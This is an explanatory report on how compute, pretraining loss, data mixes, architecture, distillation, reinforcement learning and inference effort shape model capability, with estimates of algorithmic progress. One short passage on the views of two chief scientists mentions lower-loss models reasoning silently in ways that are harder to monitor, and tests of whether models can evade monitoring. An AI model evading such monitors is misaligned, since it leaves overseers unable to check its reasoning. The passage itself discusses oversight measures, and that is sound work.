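The exponent for code may well be different, and better methods could replace much of the compute. But the same reduction in loss could be one year's routine progress or out of reach for a decade, depending on the loss floor, which nobody has measured. A developer can estimate the floor by fitting a scaling law to many training runs, though the estimate is an extrapolation and depends on the formula used.

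The floor also affects comparisons of how far loss has fallen. Anthropic's loss fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. But if the floors were 0.1 for Anthropic's text and 0.6 for OpenAI's, Anthropic would have removed 36% of its avoidable loss and OpenAI 59%. Other floors could reverse the order.

Pretraining loss is a better indicator than compute of what a pretrained model has learned, but its lowest achievable value is unknown, and the same reduction in loss can represent different amounts of progress. Compute, by contrast, is measured in a fixed unit, the number of operations.

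### Where the two chief scientists agree

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less about prediction than their exchange might suggest. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and accepts that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心, he also considers it a much better indicator of capability than total training compute, because algorithmic progress has weakened the link between compute and results. Pachocki had already listed reasoning as something that loss doesn't capture, and he proposed basing limits on loss together with other measurements.

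Both want to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and both think developers should share data that they previously kept secret. Kaplan also accepts part of the case for watching pretraining closely. Models with a lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. But he argues that the models used as monitors will improve as well.

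They disagree mainly about how much a limit should rely on loss. Pachocki would build the limit around loss because he sees it as an early signal of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning and add ECI or a similar index measured after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have outside evaluators work inside the companies with access to unreleased models, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to allow.

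## What changes capability when scale stays the same?

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but very different scores, mainly because OpenAI used so much reinforcement learning on o1 and o3. Developers can also change scores without adding parameters or pretraining tokens by choosing different training text, changing the shape of the network, using a larger model as a teacher, or letting the model reason longer before it answers. Some of these changes need no extra compute, while others use a lot that the 6ND rule doesn't count.

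### What parameters and tokens leave unexplained

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) gathered 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They kept only dense models without post-training. From each model's documentation they recorded design choices, such as the share of code in the training text and the number of layers. They then trained decision-tree models to predict benchmark scores, first from parameters and tokens alone and then with whichever design choices reduced the error. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on models left out of the fit.

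| Benchmark | Always guessing the median score | Parameters and tokens only | Design choices added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Accounting for design choices cut prediction error by 3% to 28% across all 13 tests. Scale still accounted for most of the improvement over guessing the median. Parameters and tokens contributed 8.3 of the 8.7 points of improvement on MMLU and 7.4 of the 10.0 on LAMBADA.

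The improvement from design choices may be slightly exaggerated, because Liu and colleagues selected them by how much they reduced the error on the same 92 models. They also can't separate the effect of a design choice from the effects of whatever else its developers did well using these data.

The most informative design choice was the share of code in the training data. Models with more than about 20–25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on tests of language and common sense, and 15–25% looked like a reasonable compromise. For models with unpublished training data, Liu and colleagues generated thousands of texts from each model using an empty prompt and classified them. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Architectural details such as the type of normalisation mattered much less, with average effects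 of about one to three points.

Liu and colleagues then trained small models, with 460 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens each and changed only the mix of text. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15–25% was best for language and code together. The effect of web text was less clear, because accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as the share of web text rose, but the loss on TruthfulQA answers was slightly better at 50% than at 30%.

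### The same model with different text

Li and colleagues tested data mixtures on their much larger mixture-of-experts model, which has 55 billion parameters. They changed the mix only in a final stage of 20 billion tokens, and compared their own choice with a hand-designed mix and three earlier methods. Parameters, tokens and compute were the same in every comparison.

| How they chose the mix | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | Weighted average of seven benchmarks |
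|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 57.3% | 32.5% | 35.4% | 49.6% |
| Small models, ignoring size | 56.9% | 33.6% | 45.0% | 51.4% |
| Earlier mixture law (DML) | 57.9% | 39.3% | 35.3% | 51.9% |
| Earlier law that includes size (SODM) | 56.6% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 52.6% |
| Li and colleagues' law | 57.7% | 37.2% | 45.1% | 53.2% |

MMLU scores hardly changed across the data mixes, while MATH scores varied by 7.4 points and HumanEval scores by 9.8. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and some of the 9.8-point spread is noise. The MATH spread is more reliable because that test has thousands of problems. No mix was best on every benchmark, so which mix looks best depends partly on the benchmark used.

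The best mix also depended on model size. Under Li and colleagues' law, the best mix for larger models had more reference and textbook material and less mathematics and code. Using one mix for a whole model family may therefore suit some sizes better than others.

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from 64 categories of text. With their best mix of categories, a model needed only a third as many training steps to match one trained on the categories in their natural proportions. They measured performance by the loss on correct answers to 52 tasks, so the reduction in steps doesn't translate directly into accuracy. Natural proportions are also an easy baseline to beat, since developers usually adjust their data.

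Finding the mix also takes compute. By default, the method uses three small training runs per category plus three more, so 64 categories require 195 runs. With 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens each, those runs would take about 10²⁰ FLOP in total, a sixth of the compute for the 1-billion-parameter model itself. The share would be negligible for a frontier model, but 6ND excludes this compute in both cases.

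Scores can change even when the data mix stays fixed. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same 120 billion tokens with the same optimizer. For one of them, the training loss was reweighted so that some parts of the data counted more than others. That model scored 50.6% on GSM8K, against 37.0% for the other, while their MMLU scores differed by only 0.4 points.

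### Shape and architecture

Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a network hardly affected its pretraining loss. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Efficiently*, confirmed this but found that shape mattered after fine-tuning. They pretrained more than 200 versions of T5, an early Google language model, for the same number of steps, then fine-tuned them on sets of language-understanding tasks. The models ranged from 5 million to 30 billion parameters.

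| Model | Layers in each half | Parameters | Pretraining loss | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 24 | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 84.4 |
| XL, deeper | 32 | 3.8 billion | 1.500 | 85.4 |
| Large, deeper | 36 | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 85.3 |

The two XL models have nearly the same pretraining loss, but the deeper one scored a point higher after fine-tuning. The deeper Large model did about as well with little more than a third of the standard XL's parameters, even though its pretraining loss was clearly worse. Ranking these models by either parameter count or pretraining loss would give the wrong order for fine-tuned performance.

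The differences are small, and Tay and colleagues' point applies to models of similar size, which are the ones developers usually have to choose between. They don't dispute that a very large model will beat a tiny one whatever their shapes. Extra depth stopped being worthwhile at around 32 to 36 layers. It also slows training, because the layers must run one after another. The models were encoder-decoders, in which one half reads the input and the other writes the output, so the advice may not apply to today's chatbots.

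A more drastic change of architecture has a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary language models with diffusion models at the same training compute, each at its best size. According to their fitted curves, an ordinary model reaches a loss of about 2.38 with 10²⁰ FLOP, and a standard diffusion model about 2.78. The diffusion model would need 12.8 times as much compute to reach the ordinary model's loss. Versions that fill in four tokens at a time, with separate networks for finished and masked text, needed 3.0 times as much.

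Part of the gap reported earlier came from how researchers measured it. They had scored diffusion models with an upper bound on loss, which gave a ratio of 17.8 in this experiment. Wang and colleagues calculated the exact loss for the order in which the models fill in tokens, and got 12.8 from the same models. They also stopped using the 6ND rule, because the compute it leaves out differs between architectures.

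### When more tokens make fine-tuning worse

Over-training a small model makes it better at predicting text, but can make it easier to damage through fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions, which put it at about the level of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

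Springer and colleagues didn't see this problem in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that model had about 430 tokens per parameter, while the 1-billion-parameter model had 2,300 before the problem appeared. If this ratio determines when the problem appears, a 7-billion-parameter model would show it at around 16 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3-8B.

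To find the cause, they trained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had trained for longer. A simplified mathematical model suggests why. Suppose that pretraining learns features one at a time, strongest first, and that learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². Each new feature is also something that noise can damage, at a cost of at least kσ, where k depends on the amount of noise and the size of the network. The net change in loss is then at least

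(k − σ)σ.

Further learning raises the loss once the remaining features are weaker than k. With k = 0.1, learning a feature of strength 0.5 can lower the loss by up to 0.2 even after accounting for the noise, but learning one of strength 0.05 raises it.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute models' fragility more to the learning rate than to the number of tokens. In SmolLM3-3B, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant. When the developers reduced the rate near the end of pretraining, both sensitivity to noise and the harm from fine-tuning rose sharply. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. In Springer and colleagues' small experiments, longer runs produced more fragile models even though the learning rate fell to zero in every run. The final learning rate therefore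 can't be the whole explanation, although longer runs also spend more steps at low rates.

Developers can limit the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's general ability. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning in smaller steps preserved more of this ability, even when the models fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage when developers move gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning, or keep some pretraining text in the training data. Two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens can therefore differ in ability because of how their developers fine-tuned them.

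### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), for example by training on the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Ordinary text shows only one continuation at each position, such as "table" after "she put the cup on the". A teacher might give 60% to "table", 15% to "shelf" and 10% to "counter", so the student learns about all three at once. If the teacher's probabilities were exactly right, the average correction to the student would be the same as from ordinary text, but with much less random variation, so the student would need fewer tokens to learn the same thing.

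The student can also train on text that the teacher generates, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. Developers can keep only the correct, clear solutions, which gives the student better examples than most web pages contain.

Either way, the student does better than its own compute would suggest because some of the work went into the teacher. Take a student with 7 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 70 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion:

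| Item | Compute |
|---|---|
| Training the student (6ND) | 4.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Running the teacher over the student's text (2N per token) | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Training the teacher | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Running the teacher takes over three times as much compute as training the student, and training the teacher takes 150 times as much. The right total for the horizontal axis depends on the question. A company that already owns the teacher needs compute only for the first two rows. Someone asking how much compute it took to create the student's abilities should count all three, although one teacher can be used to train many students.

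Distillation can't make up for a small model's lack of parameters. If it worked purely like extra data, then under the Hoffmann formula it could at most remove this student's penalty for limited training tokens, which is 0.157 nats. The penalty of 0.186 nats for having only 7 billion parameters would remain.

Outsiders often can't tell how much of this has happened. The Phi and SmolLM models in Liu and colleagues' sample trained partly on synthetic text, which other models wrote. Their token counts include that text, but the 6ND rule leaves out the compute used to produce it.

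### How to count reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program gives each a mark of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely. Each answer's weight in training is its mark minus the average mark. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

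In reinforcement learning, a model with N parameters uses about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) per token to write an answer and another 6N to learn from it, so the total is at least 8N per token. In the standard set-up of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the model writes 768 answers of up to 14,336 tokens each at every step. For the 8-billion-parameter model, at 8N per token, that comes to at most about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per step.

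Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours rather than FLOP. The two measures can differ a lot because a model writes one token at a time, which often leaves a chip partly idle. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. That would be 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP if each chip averaged 10¹⁵ operations per second, but only 7.2 × 10²² at a fifth of that speed. One of their improvements reduced idle time and reached about the same final performance sooner. This looks like better learning when plotted against GPU-hours, but much of the gain would disappear if performance were plotted against FLOP.

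They describe the results with a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The table uses those two ceilings, with invented values for the other constants: R₀ is 0.25, B is 2, and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours for the low-ceiling recipe and 4,000 for the high-ceiling recipe.

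| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 0.52 | Ceiling of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 38.5% | 32.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.6% | 43.0% |
| 8,000 | 50.4% | 53.8% |
| 32,000 | 51.9% | 60.4% |

A developer who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in real runs with larger batches and longer answers, both of which slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. Many other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers, mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Three repeats of the same run suggested an error margin of about 0.02 on the ceiling, so a difference of 0.09 is well outside the noise.

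The ceiling also depends on the pretrained model. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Adding pretraining and RL compute into one total would therefore hide the fact that an extra GPU-hour of RL improves some models more than others.

The forecasts were accurate but fairly short-range. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run correctly predicted the result at 100,000. For the mixture-of-experts model, the forecast extended from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. The held-out test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while scores on the held-out problems kept rising.

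*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the sigmoid with a line that is straight on a logarithmic compute axis and has no ceiling. Both fitted the training runs almost perfectly. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. The curve usually flattens only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford, so a ceiling estimated from a short run depends largely on the chosen formula.

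RL used to be a small part of total training compute. Khatri and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Leaving that out would barely move a point on a logarithmic axis. But they report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. If RL grew tenfold from DeepSeek's share while pretraining stayed the same, it would add 37.5% to the pretraining figure, and another tenfold increase would make it most of the total.

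### One model, many scores

Many reasoning models let the user choose how much effort to spend on an answer. With more effort, the model generates more reasoning tokens, each of which takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters. Two hypothetical models, A and B, each have 70 billion active parameters. Model B trained on ten times as many tokens as model A, so it used ten times the training compute.

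| Effort | Tokens per answer | Inference compute per answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 7 × 10¹³ FLOP | 48% | 60% |
| Medium | 5,000 | 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 62% | 73% |
| High | 50,000 | 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 74% | 83% |

At equal effort, model B, which used ten times the training compute, leads model A by 9 to 12 points. Comparing model A at high effort with model B at low effort would make the extra compute appear to lower the score by 14 points, while comparing model A at low effort with model B at high effort would make it appear to raise the score by 35.

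Model A's three scores span 26 points, although its training compute is the same for all three. On Denain's trend for GPQA Diamond, a 26-point gain corresponds to about 150 times as much training compute. Publishing only the best score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, makes models easier to compare but hides how much compute the model used to reach it. At high effort, a billion answers from model A would take 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as it took to train Llama 3-70B.

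A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem. Khatri and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem, which estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 16 attempts is right can give a much higher score. If every problem has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, the average is 30% but the any-of-16 score is 99.7%. Both scores are 30% if the model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. Readers therefore can't convert one score into the other without results for individual problems.

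### What a fair chart must report

A single compute figure can't describe how a developer made a model and how an evaluator tested it. Tay and colleagues were already asking researchers in 2021 to report parameters, operations and speed together, because the three don't always rise together. A chart of current models needs a longer label for each point:

| Entry | What to state |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | FLOP and how the developer counted them; active and total parameters; tokens, including repeats |
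| Post-training | FLOP and GPU-hours for fine-tuning and RL, with the writing of answers included |
| Help from other models | Which teachers the developer used, and the compute for running them |
| Inference | Effort setting, average tokens per answer, number of attempts and how the evaluator chose among them |
| Data | Shares of web text, code, mathematics and synthetic text; latest date of the text; checks for benchmark questions |

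If a model has several effort settings, a chart of scores against training compute should show a vertical line through all its scores or compare every model at the same inference budget. If a developer hasn't disclosed its RL or teacher compute, the pretraining figure is only a lower bound on the total, which the chart could show with an arrow pointing right from the model's position.

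## How fast does the link between compute and capability shift?

A curve of scores against training compute goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute. Better data mixes, better training settings and reinforcement learning all do this, so the curve for newer models lies to the left of the older one. Researchers call this shift algorithmic progress and measure it by how fast the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls. The name is a little narrow, because Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also counts better data and training techniques.

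If efficiency improves sixfold every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two.

Effective compute is a model's training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If efficiency improves 36-fold over the next two years, a model trained then with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have an effective compute of 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is how much a developer using today's methods would need to match it. In principle, models from different years should all fall on one curve when their scores are plotted against effective compute. But researchers can't observe the efficiency gain directly. They infer it from scores, so the models fit one curve partly because of how effective compute is calculated.

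The assumed rate makes a huge difference. All four rates in this table come from published estimates.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP | After two years | Time for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 months |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3.0 months |
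| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 2.0 months |

After two years, the highest and lowest rates give answers that differ by a factor of 400.

### From threefold to sixtyfold

The lowest figure is historical. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper whose lead author, Anson Ho, also led the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the paper covered 2012 to 2023, concentrated on pretraining, and found that the compute needed for a given level fell about threefold a year. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.)

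The sixfold figure comes from the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025. They assumed that

capability = k ln C + b,

where C is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

They estimated k within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because the models in each family share a recipe and differ in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

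The weak point is k, as the results for each family show:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

A flatter slope implies faster algorithmic progress, because if compute explains less of the observed improvement, better methods must explain more. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best recipe at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

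Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. With compute held fixed, it would have risen by about 0.3 units a year, so their central estimate is that better methods account for roughly half of the increase.

Some of the difference between threefold and sixfold may be due to a real acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and heavy reinforcement learning arrived. An estimate from data ending in 2023 could not have included that change. The newer estimate is also broader because it counts gains from longer answers as algorithmic progress, although part of those gains comes from inference compute.

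MIRI's post instead measures what it calls catch-up progress, or how quickly later developers can reproduce a capability level that somebody has already reached. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it selects the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median slope across levels is a 16-fold reduction in compute a year. An average weighted towards the levels rated most informative in the post is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly 60-fold. The post's forecast for the following year is a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

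Catch-up estimates can be too high because the first model to reach a level used more compute than it needed. Suppose a developer reaches some level with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the best existing methods would have needed only 10²⁵. A year later, another developer reaches the same level with 2 × 10²⁴. The lowest compute used to reach that level has fallen 20-fold, but the best methods have improved only fivefold.

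A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the estimate was high mostly because it relied on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Dropping those data points lowered the weighted average only from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude a year, which is still about 44-fold, and the commenter conceded the point. The catch-up rate is useful for predicting when a second company will match today's best model, but it overstates how fast the best methods are improving.

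Distillation widens the gap between the two rates. A small model that learned from a large one can match an old record using very little compute, if the large model's compute is not counted. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

### Gains that grow with scale

All of these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some improvements don't. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), gives the example of the switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2017 and 2018. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Transformers were much better, and their advantage grew as developers scaled up.

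Scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is a/C^γ for an old method and b/C^δ for a new one. If γ and δ are equal, the new method saves the same proportion of compute everywhere, and one multiplier describes it. If δ is larger, the curves cross at some compute C₀, and above that point the saving grows as

(C/C₀)^(δ/γ − 1).

With invented values of 1.2 for δ/γ and 10¹⁹ FLOP for C₀, the new method at 10²⁰ FLOP matches the old one given 1.6 times as much compute. The multiple rises to 4 at 10²² FLOP and 16 at 10²⁵. At 10¹⁸ FLOP the new method is worse than the old one, so a laboratory that tested it only on very small models would reject it.

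This may be why small experiments find slow progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a representative open training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and better models the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. If these gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below even the historical estimate. Patel and Han studied only public recipes and only pretraining, so scale isn't the only possible reason for the slow progress they found.

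In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts might be worth 1.1 times as much compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as much at 10²⁵. He then shows that a company's measured rate of progress depends on the compute level at which it makes the comparison. In another invented example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, and with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better algorithms in 2026.

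| Comparison in Davidson's example | Compute the 2026 algorithms use | Compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match them | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the scale of the 2026 model | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 times |
| At the scale of the 2025 model | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 times |

Both answers are right, but they suit different questions. Davidson wants to know whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware. The lower figure fits his question because training runs wouldn't be getting bigger. He guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies use the first kind of comparison. But he thinks the bias is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and scale doesn't change much in that time.

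The bias could be large over longer periods. If developers increase their compute a thousandfold while adopting methods that work best at large scale, some of the measured algorithmic progress results from the extra compute. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their rate might differ between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but say they had too little data to test this.

### A regression that favours scale

Mertens and colleagues tried to separate compute from methods statistically, using models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted

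ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + date effect + developer effect + model effect,

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The date effect is the same for every model from a given period, and represents progress shared by the whole field. The developer effect represents an advantage that one company has in all its models, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title. The model effect is whatever remains.

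The estimated β is 0.79, so tenfold compute takes a model from 30% to about 49%. The date effect rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly rate is roughly 3.5-fold, close to the historical estimate.

For the best models, this was small beside the growth in compute. Here is how the regression accounts for the difference between Llama 2-70B, which scored 30.2%, and GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%:

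| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Mertens and colleagues conclude that 80–90% of performance at the frontier comes from scale, but across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores.

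The large negative model effect looks suspicious because the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is probably several times too high. A model that used less compute than the regression assumes will look less efficient than it is. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, then with the same β, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the model effect would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5. Compute would still be by far the largest contribution.

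The split between compute and shared progress depends on the slope, β. When Mertens and colleagues kept only the 61 larger models from major developers, β fell to 0.47 and the date effect rose to 0.80. Compute would then account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points of log-odds, or two-thirds. Shared progress would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about 50, instead of 7.5. For the 61 smaller models, the multiplier is only 1.7.

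New methods that help most at large scale would produce this pattern. But the samples are small, and errors in the compute figures could also produce it. The larger models include the proprietary ones whose compute is a guess, and such errors flatten the slope of capability against compute and make the release date seem to matter more.

Mertens and colleagues also measured catch-up progress, and their data produce the same spread as the published estimates, depending on which models are compared. The least compute with which a major developer's model scored 15% on MMLU-Pro fell from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, a factor of 50. Including small developers raises the factor to about 8,000. Even spread over the sample's full two and a half years, these are yearly gains of about 5-fold for major developers and 36-fold for all developers, compared with 3.5-fold for the average model.

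The models that needed the least compute also had help from other models that isn't counted in the compute figures. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the 50-fold decline, is a cut-down version of a larger model that also served as its teacher. Microsoft has the second-largest developer effect, equivalent to a 60-fold difference in compute relative to small developers, and its Phi models learned partly from text generated by other models. Mertens and colleagues include teacher models in their definition of secret sauce, so the omission isn't a mistake, but a company without a teacher model couldn't achieve the same reduction in compute.

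### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan, by contrast, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some of those advanced the frontier. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and Kaplan's co-author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, said outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he can't see their data.

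Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore used less than five times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The limit also covers post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on Twitter. So Anthropic can't have stayed below 10²⁶ just by moving compute from pretraining to a stage it didn't count.

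Anthropic had earlier made a similar statement to the business professor Ethan Mollick. It told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Mollick reported this in a note added to his own article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, and Willison (2025) quotes the note. The new statement suggests that many of those later models still didn't reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

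Anthropic's disclosure gives an upper limit on the compute used by most of its models, but no figure for any individual model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than this limit. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos used about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on how much computing power Anthropic had. The disclosure doesn't rule out that figure.

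Nesov's estimates show how easily outsiders can misjudge training compute. He first guessed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the 6ND rule. After the disclosure, he changed the guesses to about 450 billion and 60, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both pairs of guesses had looked plausible, but the resulting compute estimates differ fourfold.

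### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the conflict disappears once one looks at how much compute grew in each comparison. If scores depend on the logarithm of effective compute, the share of an improvement that comes from better methods is

t log m / (t log m + log g),

where t is the time in years, m is the yearly efficiency gain and g is the growth in training compute. The table applies the threefold and sixfold rates to four cases. The Claude row is hypothetical, because Anthropic hasn't published compute for individual models.

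| Comparison | Years | Growth in compute | Share from methods at 3 times a year | Share at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B to GPT-4.5, with the compute Mertens and colleagues used | 1.6 | 5,000 times | 17% | 25% |
| The same, with a tenth of that compute for GPT-4.5 | 1.6 | 500 times | 22% | 32% |
| GPT-4 to Mythos, at Greenblatt's guess | 3.1 | 48 times | 47% | 59% |
| GPT-4 to a Claude model from mid-2026 at 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.25 | 4.8 times | 70% | 79% |

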